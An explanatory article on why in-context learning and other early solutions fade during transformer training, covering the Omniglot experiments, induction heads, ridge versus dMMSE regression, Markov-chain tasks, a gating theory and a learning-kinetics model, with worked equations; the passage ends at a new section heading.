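# Why transient solutions fade in neural network training

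## What does it mean for a network to lose a solution it has learned?

A neural network learns by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, gives the network examples, measures how far its answers are from the correct ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error, called the training loss. Over a long run the loss mostly falls, but a falling loss doesn't mean that the network keeps everything it has learned.

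In some training runs, a network learns one way of solving its task, uses it for a long time, and then replaces it with another, while the data stay the same and the loss keeps falling. Researchers call this transience, or fading. The best-studied case comes from small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained such networks for far longer than earlier work had, and found that the networks first gained and then lost the ability to learn from examples in their input.

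A solution, or strategy, is a way of computing the answer that a network implements at some point in training. Two different solutions can agree on every training example. For example, a network trained on sums could store a table of the sums in its training set or carry out addition, and the two would give different answers only on new sums. A loss curve therefore cannot reveal a change of solution by itself, so experiments on fading depend on test inputs for which the candidate solutions give different answers. A solution has faded when it no longer determines the network's output, though parts of it may well remain in the weights.

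### Transformers and induction heads

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (usually pieces of text, though images and numbers also work) and holds a vector for each one. Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads, and each head weights the earlier positions by a learned measure of how well they match the current one, then copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the same running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers affect one another only through it, and whatever one layer writes there stays until another layer deletes it. The channel has a fixed width, which was 64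 dimensions in the main 2023 experiments.

A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out one computation. The circuit that matters most for fading is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If A came just before B earlier in the sequence and A now comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of B. It needs two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each position, so B's position now contains information about A. When A recurs, the second head uses that information to find B's position and copies B to the output. The rule holds for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues also argue for a looser version in which the second A need only resemble the first, like two people's drawings of the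 same letter.

Induction heads are one mechanism for in-context learning (ICL), which means using examples in the input to answer, without changing the weights. For example, if a prompt labels some film reviews "blip" and others "blop" and ends with an unlabeled review, the model can learn what the labels mean only from the prompt. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, as when a language model names the capital of Peru.

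### The 2023 observation

Chan, Santoro and colleagues introduced the experimental design in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) to find out which properties of the training data produce ICL without explicit training for it. They used Omniglot, which has 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, then a query image whose label the network had to predict. Some sequences were "bursty", meaning that the query's character also appeared among the eight. Training on a larger share of bursty sequences produced more ICL and less IWL.

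Chan and colleagues also noticed that some of their networks began with ICL and drifted towards IWL. This happened when part of the training data was not bursty, which makes sense because a network has nothing to copy in a sequence with no example of the query's character. The network can reduce its loss on such sequences only by storing the labels.

The 2023 experiment ruled out that explanation by making every training sequence bursty. Three of the eight pairs showed the query's character. Three more showed a single distractor character, so that picking the most frequent label would not work. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could answer every sequence either by finding the matching image in the input and copying its label, or by recognising the character and recalling its label from the weights.

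Two tests distinguished these strategies. The ICL test used four images from each of two characters and replaced their labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence. Labels stored in the weights don't help on this test, and a network without ICL scores 50% because the scoring considers only the outputs 0 and 1. The IWL test kept the training labels but left the query's character out of the eight image-label pairs, so the network had to rely on its weights. Chance accuracy was 1 in 1,600.

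The default network had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 classes (characters) with 20 exemplars (drawings) each. Chan and colleagues had stopped at 5 × 10⁵ training steps, before ICL reached its peak. Singh and colleagues ran the same setting for up to 5 × 10⁷ steps, a hundred times longer. Accuracy on the ICL test rose to a peak, then declined until ICL disappeared, while accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Both random seeds showed this pattern.

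Repeated training sequences cannot be the cause, since there are more than 10²⁷ possible sequences and a full run uses fewer than two billion. The loss fell even though accuracy on the training sequences was already 100%, which is possible because the loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label. Raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% cuts the loss about tenfold without changing any answers.

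The evidence that ICL declined is strong, but the evidence about what replaced it is thinner. Accuracy on the IWL test rose very slowly, which the paper attributes to the test's unfamiliar form, because the query's character was always present in the input during training. An appendix reports a variant test in which the correct label appeared in the input beside the wrong image. Accuracy on this test started to rise sooner, which suggests that the network was using its input and its weights together.

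### What changed the peak and the decline

Depth had no consistent effect on in-context learning (ICL). An 18-layer network reached a lower peak than the 12-layer one, and ICL faded at a similar rate regardless of depth.

The composition of the data mattered much more. Adding classes raised the peak and made the decline gentler. Adding exemplars per class (10, then 15, then 20) also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Singh and colleagues then held the total number of images at 256,000 and compared 12,800 classes of 20 exemplars with 1,600 classes of 160. The many-class version kept ICL better on both measures, and the version with 160 exemplars per class did worse than the ordinary one with 20. They tentatively suggest that with more classes, each class appears less often in training, which would slow the network in storing its label.

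Experiments with skewed data supported the same conclusion. In natural language a few words are very common and most are rare, roughly following Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the item of rank $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, ICL peaked much later and the decline that followed was shallow. With $\alpha = 2$, ICL never appeared, because a few classes then dominate the data and the network can memorise them.

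To get closer to language, the same paper replaced the images with token embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words and word fragments, from the four sizes of Meta's first LLaMa model. Clustering the embeddings produced two datasets per model, each with 3,200 classes of five tokens. ICL faded in all eight datasets, with lower peaks and on a shorter timescale than for the images. It also emerged less reliably, and not at all from one random initialisation. A wider residual stream and a penalty on large weights each made ICL last longer, and both results are relevant to why it fades.

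None of this involved training a full language model. Language has many "classes" and a Zipfian skew, and both properties postponed fading in Singh and colleagues' experiments. They suggest this as one reason nobody had documented the effect in large models, which is a reasonable guess that their data cannot test.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced this rise and fall in a much smaller network, with two attention layers and no MLPs, but interpreted it differently. They found little or no pure IWL at the end of training. The later solution was a hybrid they named context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which uses stored associations but needs the correct label to be present in the input.

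### Two test beds with known solutions

Nobody can write down exactly what a network using pure ICL would output on handwritten characters. For two other tasks, researchers can compute the answers each candidate solution would give and measure how far the network's outputs are from each solution's answers at every stage of training.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first task, in-context linear regression with a finite pool of tasks. Each task in the pool is a hidden vector $w$, which has eight components in the standard setting. The network receives up to 16 pairs $(x_j, y_j)$, where $y_j = w^\top x_j$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and must predict each $y_j$ from $x_j$ and the pairs before it. Before training, the experimenter draws $M$ task vectors from a Gaussian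 distribution, where $M$ is called the task diversity, and every training sequence uses one of them. The inputs and noise are new in each sequence, so the network can memorise only the pool of vectors.

One solution ignores the pool. The ridge predictor estimates the task by regularised least squares on the examples in the input,

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

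where the rows of $X$ are the inputs $x_j$ so far and $y$ lists their targets. The dMMSE predictor (for discrete minimum mean squared error) uses the pool. It averages the $M$ training vectors, giving each a weight according to how well it fits the examples:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j)^2\right) w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j)^2\right)}.$$

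A one-dimensional case shows how ridge and dMMSE differ. Suppose the pool contains just two tasks, with slopes $+1$ and $-1$, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, and the input contains one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.4$. Ridge estimates a slope of 0.32. dMMSE estimates 0.92, because it averages over only the two slopes in the pool, and $+1$ fits the example far better than $-1$. If more examples with the same values arrive, ridge approaches 0.4 and dMMSE approaches 1. dMMSE is therefore the better choice for sequences from the training pool, but it does not converge to the correct slope for a new task whose slope is 0.4.

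dMMSE achieves the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for any finite $M$, and ridge achieves the lowest possible loss on new tasks from the same Gaussian. Raventós and colleagues found that fully trained transformers end near dMMSE when $M$ is small and near ridge when $M$ is above a threshold, which lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks for their larger model. The ridge solution fades below this threshold. In a smaller model, the distance to ridge shrank and then grew as the network moved to dMMSE. The turning point came later with more tasks, scaling as about $M^{0.47}$, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by about 40%.

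Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) named the phenomenon "transient ridge" in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* and replicated it with a separate set of models. They credit Panwar and colleagues with first noticing that the loss on new tasks falls and then rises, though the learning curves of Raventós and colleagues already have that shape.

The second task is the prediction of sequences from a finite set of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one; a table called the transition matrix lists them. In the version of Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, there are 10 states, and the experimenter fixes $N$ random transition matrices in advance, where $N$ (the task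 diversity again) ranges from 4 to 2,048. Each training sequence has 512 steps from one of these chains, and a two-layer transformer learns to predict every next state. The generalising solution counts. It estimates the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ as

$$\frac{1 + n_{ij}}{10 + n_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of such moves in the sequence so far and $n_i$ the number of moves out of $i$. An induction head can do this, because it finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed. The memorising solution works out which of the $N$ stored chains probably produced the sequence and predicts from their matrices. Each solution also has a cruder variant that uses only the overall frequency of the states and ignores their order.

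With 128 chains, Park and colleagues saw an induction head form after roughly 600 steps, and the error dropped on both the training chains and new ones. Then the error began to rise on the new chains only. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) maps where this happens as the number of chains, $K$, varies. When $K$ is small, the network goes from the crude frequency count to memorising and never generalises well. At intermediate $K$, it generalises to unseen chains for a while and then drifts into memorising. Above a second, higher threshold, the paper's evidence suggests that the network would go on generalising indefinitely.

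The terms ICL and IWL are harder to apply to these two tasks because the solutions that memorise the training tasks also learn in context. The dMMSE predictor uses the examples in the input, as ridge does, and a network that memorises Markov chains still has to identify the current chain from the sequence. In both tasks, the network loses the ability to handle tasks from outside the training pool.

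### Grokking, and what an explanation must cover

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets of algorithmic problems and found that performance on unseen problems could jump from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted its training data. Here the memorising solution comes first and the generalising solution replaces it. Singh and colleagues (2023) called the fading of in-context learning in a sense the opposite of grokking. Together, the two cases rule out any account in which networks always drift towards memorisation or always towards generality. "Earlier solution" and "later solution" are therefore safer terms than "generalising solution" and "memorising solution", since they apply in both directions.

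An explanation of fading has to answer three questions, and the 2023 paper already posed versions of all of them.

For regression and Markov chains, the mathematics partly explains why the later solution replaces the earlier one. With a finite pool of tasks, the memorising predictor has the lower training loss. The handwritten characters are harder to explain, because either strategy can label every training sequence correctly, so the later solution's advantage must come from something other than training accuracy.

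Carroll and colleagues note that the later solution's lower loss makes it unsurprising that it eventually replaces the earlier one, but does not explain why the earlier one appears at all. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, describe this as a paradox. A network best satisfies the training objective by treating every input as coming from one of the training tasks, so a network that handles new tasks well must have fallen short of that optimum. Yet networks regularly pass through such a state, and some stay there for most of a long run.

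Why does training remove the earlier solution instead of keeping it alongside the later one? A network might store the labels and leave its induction heads unchanged. Chan and colleagues obtained networks capable of both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) by training on data with a Zipf exponent of 1, and large language models clearly combine the two. But Chan and colleagues took their measurements within the first 5 × 10⁵ steps. In the much longer runs of 2023, stopping training at the right moment seemed to be the only effective way to get both abilities in one network.

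## Why does the later solution fit the training data better?

Training moves a network towards lower loss, so a long enough run should end with whichever of two reachable solutions has the lower loss on the training distribution. Most accounts of fading assume this, but it still has to be shown in each case that the later solution has a lower loss, because the earlier one may already answer every training example correctly.

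### Two slopes

In the regression task, the size of the gap is a matter of calculation. Take again the pool with just two tasks, slopes $+1$ and $-1$, and noise variance 0.25. The input now contains one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.6$. Ridge shrinks the observed slope a little:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{0.6}{1 + 0.25} = 0.48.$$

dMMSE weights each stored slope by its fit. The slope $+1$ misses $y$ by 0.4 and gets the weight $\exp(-0.4^2/0.5) \approx 0.726$, while $-1$ misses by 1.6 and gets $\exp(-1.6^2/0.5) \approx 0.006$. The average is

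$$\hat{w}_{\text{dMMSE}} \approx \frac{0.726 - 0.006}{0.726 + 0.006} \approx 0.98.$$

If the example came from the pool, the true slope is almost certainly $+1$, so dMMSE is off by 0.02 and ridge by 0.52. If it came from a new task with slope 0.5, ridge is off by 0.02 and dMMSE by 0.48.

A single example could mislead because its $y$ depends on the noise. The table below therefore gives the expected squared error of the estimated slope, taken over the noise, when every example has $x = 1$.

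| Training pool | Test task | Examples in input | Ridge | dMMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1, -1$ | from the pool | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| $+1, -1$ | new, slope 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| $+1, -1$ | from the pool | 4 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| $+1, +0.5, 0, -0.5, -1$ | from the pool | 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Training sequences come only from the pool, so the training loss does not penalize dMMSE for its large error on the new task.

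With four examples instead of one, the gap on pool tasks is about half as large. Carroll and colleagues point out that, on pool tasks, both estimates approach the true task as examples accumulate. The two differ most at early positions, especially where there are no more examples than the task has dimensions. Memorising the pool therefore reduces the loss mostly at the start of each sequence.

Adding tasks also shrinks the gap. With five slopes in the pool, the example $y = 0.6$ gives a dMMSE estimate of 0.51, close to ridge's 0.48, and the advantage on pool tasks drops from 0.13 to about 0.02. Ridge is the best predictor for Gaussian tasks, and a large pool drawn from a Gaussian closely resembles the Gaussian, so for any fixed input the dMMSE estimate converges to the ridge estimate as $M$ grows. Turnbull and Simon plot the errors of both predictors for tasks in eight dimensions, and the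 curves merge as the pool grows. Convergence is slower in higher dimensions because a finite pool covers less of the space. At $2^{20}$ tasks, Raventós and colleagues found that dMMSE moved further from ridge as the dimension rose from 8 to 32.

The gap never closes completely at any finite $M$, though, so if loss alone decided the outcome, every network trained on a finite pool would eventually memorise it. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained above their diversity threshold did not. Doubling the number of sequences per task brought these networks' predictions closer to ridge, although dMMSE would have given a lower training loss. Running the smaller model four times as long did not move the threshold, which suggests that too little training was not the reason.

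The Markov chain task gives a similar result. Gibson and colleagues measured how long a network takes, after the generalising solution appears, to reach a lower training loss than that solution's. The wait grew roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains. On that fit, the wait quadruples from 3,000 chains to 5,000, and again from 5,000 to 6,000. It becomes infinite at around 7,000 chains, even though memorising the chains would still lower the loss. Something besides loss must therefore matter, and Carroll and colleagues propose that it is the complexity of the memorising solution.

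### When both solutions get every label right

Singh and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that, for the handwritten characters, recalling a label from the network's weights might have a lower loss than copying it from the input because an induction head also copies a little of the wrong images' labels. The head finds the matching image through a softmax, which turns match scores into positive attention weights that add up to one, so the wrong images keep some weight however good the match is.

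Suppose an attention head puts 95% of its weight on the correct label and the network outputs this mixture directly. The answer is right, but the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$. Predicting a stored label with probability 0.999 gives a loss of only about 0.001, so training would continue to favor the stored label.

It is unclear whether soft matching raises the loss this much in practice. Later parts of a network can amplify a copied label, so a 95% match might still yield a probability very close to one. The 2023 paper left testing this to future work. The best support for the explanation came in 2025, when Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the input identical to the query and ICL stopped fading.

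### A gate between recall and copying

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, built a theory around this kind of comparison. (This is Bryan Chan's group. Stephanie Chan led the 2022 Omniglot study.) Their model answers an input $\tilde{x}$, made up of $L$ labelled examples and a query $x$, with

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\, g(x) + (1 - \alpha(\tilde{x}))\, h(\tilde{x}).$$

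The in-weight predictor $g$ uses only the query, looking up label probabilities in a table with a separate entry for every possible query. The in-context predictor $h$ is a simplified induction head. It mixes the labels in the input, giving more weight to examples closer to the query, and adds a small probability $\epsilon$ to every label so that the loss stays finite. The gate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and can vary between inputs.

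How well $g$ does depends on how often the query has come up. With $C$ classes and $N_x$ earlier sightings of the query, a good table's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

$$\frac{C-1}{2} \cdot \frac{\ln N_x}{N_x},$$

which is large for a rare query and shrinks towards zero as sightings accumulate. The loss of $h$ has a floor that more training doesn't lower. If $k$ of the $L$ labels in the input are wrong for the query, the cross-entropy of $h$ is at least

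$$\frac{k(1 - C\epsilon)}{k + (L-k)\,e^{2\sqrt{B}}} + (C-1)\epsilon,$$

where $B$ limits how far the head can stretch the distances between inputs. This is close to the soft-matching conjecture in the form of an inequality. A sharper head (larger $B$) lowers the floor but does not remove it.

Bryan Chan and colleagues plot these bounds for $L = 8$, $C = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $B = 1$, with a main label that is correct 99.9% of the time. With four wrong labels in the input, the loss of copying cannot fall below about 0.13, while the loss of recall tends to about 0.01. Using only the leading term above, recall has the lower loss by the time the query has appeared about 200 times. With one wrong label, the floor for copying is about 0.03, and the same calculation gives roughly 1,900 appearances.

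The network therefore tends to copy labels for rare classes, and seeing a class repeatedly is enough to shift it towards recall. Because the gate works on each input separately, the network can switch to recall for common classes while still copying labels for rare ones. This fits the 2022 finding that Zipfian data produced both abilities at once.

This comparison uses the error on new data, which a network can't access directly during training. Bryan Chan and colleagues address this with regret, which is the total loss a learner accumulates minus the total loss of the best fixed setting chosen in hindsight. When each training example is new, the loss on it is computed before it changes the weights, so the running loss can stand in for test error. They prove that the gated model's regret against the best table is at most the regret of learning the gate plus the regret of learning the table.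 With ordinary gradient methods, both of these regrets grow more slowly than the number of examples, so the model's average loss converges to that of the best table or better.

The best gate in hindsight picks whichever predictor has the smaller total loss on that input. A table that predicts badly at first has to make up for its early losses, so a gate that followed this rule exactly would switch to recall some time after recall had become the better predictor. The bound doesn't account for learning $h$, so it doesn't explain how an induction head forms.

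Recall does not always end up fitting the training data better than copying. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each time a label appears, it is independently flipped with probability 0.1. Copying the one relevant label from the input then fails 18% of the time, while recalling the usual label fails 10% of the time. But if the input and target labels are always flipped together, copying never fails, and recall still fails 10% of the time.

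### Testing the gate

Bryan Chan and colleagues tested whether real transformers behave this way by training two-layer networks on five common and five rare synthetic classes, with 90% of the queries from the common ones. Each input had one labelled example, which belonged to the query's class 90% of the time. To estimate how well copying and recall could each do, they also trained one reference network only on inputs with a relevant example and another only on inputs without one. They tested for ICL by swapping labels within the common group and within the rare group, so that recall gave wrong answers.

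With moderate noise in the inputs ($\sigma = 0.2$), ICL faded as the training set grew. The fading coincided with the recall network catching up with the copying network, and it happened earlier for common classes. At $\sigma = 0.4$, the recall network never caught up, and ICL did not fade at any training set size tested. Raising the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 made ICL last longer, as the theory predicts, because a bigger table takes longer to fill.

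Most of these results compare separate networks trained on datasets of different sizes, which isn't quite the same as one network changing over time. The group also followed single runs on Omniglot, with 20 common and 1,603 rare characters. ICL appeared on the rare characters and later faded, but it never appeared on the common ones. Each common character comes up about as often in the first 200 steps as a rare one does in 100,000.

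Two of the Omniglot results fit the theory less well. With heavy noise ($\sigma = 1.0$), the recall network never did better than the copying network, yet the transformer lost ICL as the dataset grew. The group call this their most surprising case. The reference networks may be poor stand-ins for what a mixed network could do, but ICL appears to have faded without the loss gap that was supposed to cause it.

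The other result that is awkward for the theory comes from noise-free data in which every input had a relevant example, so copying and recall could both be perfect. This is the closest match to the 2023 setting. ICL persisted for millions of training steps on the synthetic classes, and on Omniglot it weakened but never disappeared completely. Predicting the outcome from the theory requires knowing which strategy ends with the lower loss. The group could not measure that, because a transformer trained only on relevant examples may still learn to recall.

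They also fine-tuned a language model, Google's Gemini Nano 1 with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where particular people live. Before fine-tuning, if the prompt placed a person in an invented city, the model always answered with that city. Afterwards it did so for four of the eight people, gave the memorised city for two and produced a garbled name for the other two. This shows that memorised answers can override the prompt. But the fine-tuning questions contained nothing to copy, so the result is weak evidence about whether ICL would fade in a language model that kept training on the same data.

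### Where a loss gap stops explaining

Nothing in the gated model removes the induction head. When $\alpha$ reaches 1 for some input, $h$ stops affecting the output there, but it works as well as before and could still answer a query with a new label. Yet in the 2023 runs, accuracy on newly labelled characters fell. Bryan Chan and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that a gate that varies smoothly will carry a preference for recall over to similar inputs where copying would work equally well. A network could then stop using its induction head without damaging it. Finding out whether real networks keep the head intact would require examining their internal circuits, because comparing losses can't show it.

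The order of the two solutions is just as hard to explain from the gap in training loss. In the gated model, copying comes first because the table fills slowly and the head is assumed to be quick to learn. The regression task has no such assumption about speed. With two slopes in the pool, dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge as soon as the input contains one example, so a learner that could reach either solution equally easily would go straight to dMMSE.

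## Why does the earlier solution appear first?

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so the solution that appears first is the one that training can build fastest from the starting weights, even if another would end with a lower loss. Learning kinetics means how fast a network learns each solution.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, expressed this idea in equations. They were testing a rival explanation, that networks generalise through in-context learning (ICL) when they lack the capacity to memorise the training set.

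### The task

Before training, Nguyen and Reddy draw $K$ random vectors, called items, and randomly label each one $+1$ or $-1$. The number of items, $K$, is the task diversity. A training sequence contains $N$ of these items with their labels, followed by a target item that repeats one of the $N$ without its label. As with the handwritten characters, the network can either copy the label from the sequence or recall it from training. The ICL test uses new items with new labels, and the test for in-weights learning (IWL) again leaves the target's copy out of the sequence.

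A transformer with one attention layer and a three-layer MLP was trained on sequences of $N = 100$ items. When $K$ was well below about 10,000, the network memorised the labels and never acquired ICL. When $K$ was well above 10,000, it acquired ICL and showed no IWL. The range of $K$ between these two outcomes was very narrow.

### Two terms that add up

To explain this threshold, Nguyen and Reddy replaced the transformer with a minimal model made of two separate parts. Each part produces a score for the label $+1$, and the model adds the scores and converts the sum $z$ into a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. One part is an MLP that receives only the target item, so all it can do is memorise. The other is an attention term that copies labels from the input:

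$$z_{\text{ATT}} = w \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot x}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta\, x_k \cdot x}}\, \ell_j .$$

Here $x$ is the target item, and $x_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the $j$-th item in the input and its label. The sharpness $\beta$ controls how strongly attention concentrates on items that resemble the target. The strength $w$ controls how much the copied label counts towards the answer.

Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so $x_j \cdot x$ is close to 1 for the copy and close to 0 for the other items. The copy therefore gets a share $e^\beta/(e^\beta + N - 1)$ of the attention. With 100 items, that share is 1% at $\beta = 0$, 7% at $\beta = 2$ and 80% at $\beta = 6$. The model has acquired ICL once $w$ and $\beta$ are both large.

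Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two parts are separate rather than deriving this from the transformer. Whether this is a good assumption depends on how well the minimal model's predictions hold in the full network.

### How the copying term grows

Both $w$ and $\beta$ start near zero. While they are small, gradient descent changes them according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta},$$

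where $t$ is training time, proportional to the number of steps. The quantity $c_1$ is the probability that the MLP on its own gives to the wrong label, averaged over the pool. It starts at about one half and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. The quantity $c_2$ rises from about one half towards one over the same period and merely restrains the growth of $w$. The factor $1/N$ is there because the copy makes up only $1/N$ of what the attention term reads at first, which makes the training signal very weak.

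A larger $w$ makes $\beta$ grow faster and vice versa, and the exponential eventually makes the growth explosive. If $\beta$ starts at zero and one ignores the small $c_2 w$ term, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 takes more than four fifths of the total waiting time. By then the copy's share of attention has risen only from 1% to just under 3%. The rest happens very quickly, which is why ICL accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then jumps.

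$\beta$ can grow only once $w$ is positive, and $w$ can become positive without any matching. Suppose 55 of the 100 labels in a sequence are $+1$. The target repeats one of the 100 items, so its label is $+1$ with probability 0.55. An attention term that averages all the labels is therefore slightly better than a guess, and this alone is enough for training to make $w$ positive.

Nguyen and Reddy removed this hint by giving every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind. The equations then no longer guarantee that $w$ and $\beta$ grow in the useful direction, and the model can settle into a worse solution where both are negative. In the transformer, the diversity threshold was much higher, and many runs never acquired ICL. Some runs stalled at partial solutions that did not occur with the ordinary data.

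### How memorising slows the growth of ICL

Because $c_1$ multiplies both growth equations, the attention term learns only from errors that the MLP still makes. As the MLP memorises more labels, it has "explained away" more of the loss, as Nguyen and Reddy put it, and the signal that trains the attention term weakens. If the MLP finishes memorising early enough, $w$ and $\beta$ stop growing before ICL forms. Until ICL suddenly arrives, the attention term contributes so little to the answer that it barely affects how fast the MLP memorises.

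One can picture $c_1$ as setting the speed of a clock:

$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\, dt' .$$

The clock keeps ordinary time at the start of training and slows down as the MLP memorises. If $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ starts at a small value $\beta_0$, ICL forms when the clock reads $N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$. With an unlimited pool of items the MLP can't memorise anything, $c_1$ stays at one half, and the clock never slows, so the time to acquire ICL is

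$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\, e^{-\beta_0} .$$

For $N = 100$ this gives a waiting time of about 251 units when $\beta_0 = 0$, 186 when $\beta_0 = 0.3$ and 338 when $\beta_0 = -0.3$. The theory fixes the unit only up to a constant. Small differences in the random starting weights therefore cause large differences in waiting time, and an unlucky start lengthens the wait more than an equally lucky one shortens it.

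The formula doesn't contain $K$ because every training sequence trains the same two numbers, $w$ and $\beta$, whichever items it includes. But memorising slows down as the pool grows, because each label comes up less often. With enough items, the copying solution therefore appears first.

Diffusion models, which generate data such as images by gradually removing noise, show a similar pattern. In experiments on synthetic data, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) found that the time a model took to generalise didn't depend on the number of training examples, but the time at which it began to memorise grew in proportion to that number.

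### A test for capacity or speed

The clock also gives a way to tell a shortage of room from a shortage of time. Let $I_K(\infty)$ be the reading the clock would approach if training never ended. ICL forms if

$$t_{\text{ICL}} < I_K(\infty).$$

If $I_K(\infty)$ is infinite, the MLP never finishes memorising, so the attention term always has errors to learn from and ICL eventually forms. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network capacity-constrained. If $I_K(\infty)$ is finite, the MLP can memorise all the labels, and the outcome depends on whether ICL forms before $I_K$ levels off. They call this case differential learning kinetics.

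A very uneven dataset can make $I_K(\infty)$ infinite even for a large MLP. Under a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, rare items that the network has not memorized make up most of the loss. This fits Stephanie Chan and colleagues' finding that skewed data favors ICL.

Nguyen and Reddy then trained MLPs by themselves, with no attention layer, to memorise pools of between 500 and 50,000 items. $I_K(\infty)$ was finite throughout, and it grew as

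$$I_K(\infty) \propto K^{0.7},$$

so ten times as many items took about five times as long. They know of no theory that predicts the exponent. But the finite value settles the question for their network, whose threshold of about 10,000 items lies well inside this range. The MLP could have stored the labels, and the network acquired ICL anyway because storing them took too long.

The threshold $K^*$ is the pool size at which the two times are equal. Since $t_{\text{ICL}}$ is proportional to $N e^{-\beta_0}$,

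$$K^* \propto \left(N e^{-\beta_0}\right)^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}\, e^{-1.43\,\beta_0} .$$

Doubling the number of items in the input should raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7, because a longer input delays ICL and gives the MLP more time to finish. The theory predicts how the threshold scales, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is near 10,000 rather than, say, 3,000.

### Checks on the transformer

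The exponent is the most demanding test of the claim that ICL comes first because the network learns it faster. That claim would be circular if the only evidence of speed were the order of arrival, but the predicted exponent of 1.43 was derived from the 0.7 measured in MLPs that cannot copy. Nguyen and Reddy trained a transformer that can both copy and memorize at many values of $N$ and $K$ and measured an exponent of 1.41.

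They measured $t_{\text{ICL}}$ without memorisation by drawing a new pool of items at every training step, and trained about 100 networks for each $N$. The median waiting time grew linearly with $N$, as predicted, and a few networks took far longer than the rest. The waiting time also grew linearly in a two-layer transformer.

Near the threshold, the theory predicts that most networks either acquire ICL fairly early or never acquire it. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with $K = 9{,}666$ that differed only in their random seeds. Most either acquired ICL fairly early or had not acquired it when training stopped at about 450,000 steps. Few networks acquire ICL late because the clock covers most of its range early and then almost stops. Suppose the clock can never exceed 250. A network that needs 240 then acquires ICL, but one that needs 260 never does, and a difference of 0.08 in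 $\beta_0$ is enough to separate them.

They also tested the assumption that the two parts simply add. Once ICL has formed, the loss on new items with a copy in the input is about $e^{-w}$. If the copy is missing, the attention term copies the label of whichever item looks most similar. That label is wrong half the time, and the average loss is about $w/2$. The two losses should therefore satisfy

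$$L_{\text{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2} \ln L_{\text{ICL}},$$

and the transformer's measured losses followed this curve closely.

These results are good for such a simple model, but they come from a small network with two labels and an easy matching problem, and Nguyen and Reddy say that capacity could still matter elsewhere. The role of capacity is harder to judge in regression, where Raventós and colleagues' networks above the diversity threshold seemed to stay with the ridge solution however long they trained. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes this. Over 100,000 steps, its networks above the threshold moved closer to both ridge and the memorising dMMSE predictor. The two predictors are nearly the same for a large pool, so approaching one partly means approaching the other, but the networks also moved steadily closer to dMMSE relative to ridge. The paper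 concludes that, with enough training, memorisation would probably replace the ridge solution at every diversity it examined. This is an extrapolation, but if it is right, part of what looks like a capacity limit is slow learning.

### The race on Markov chains

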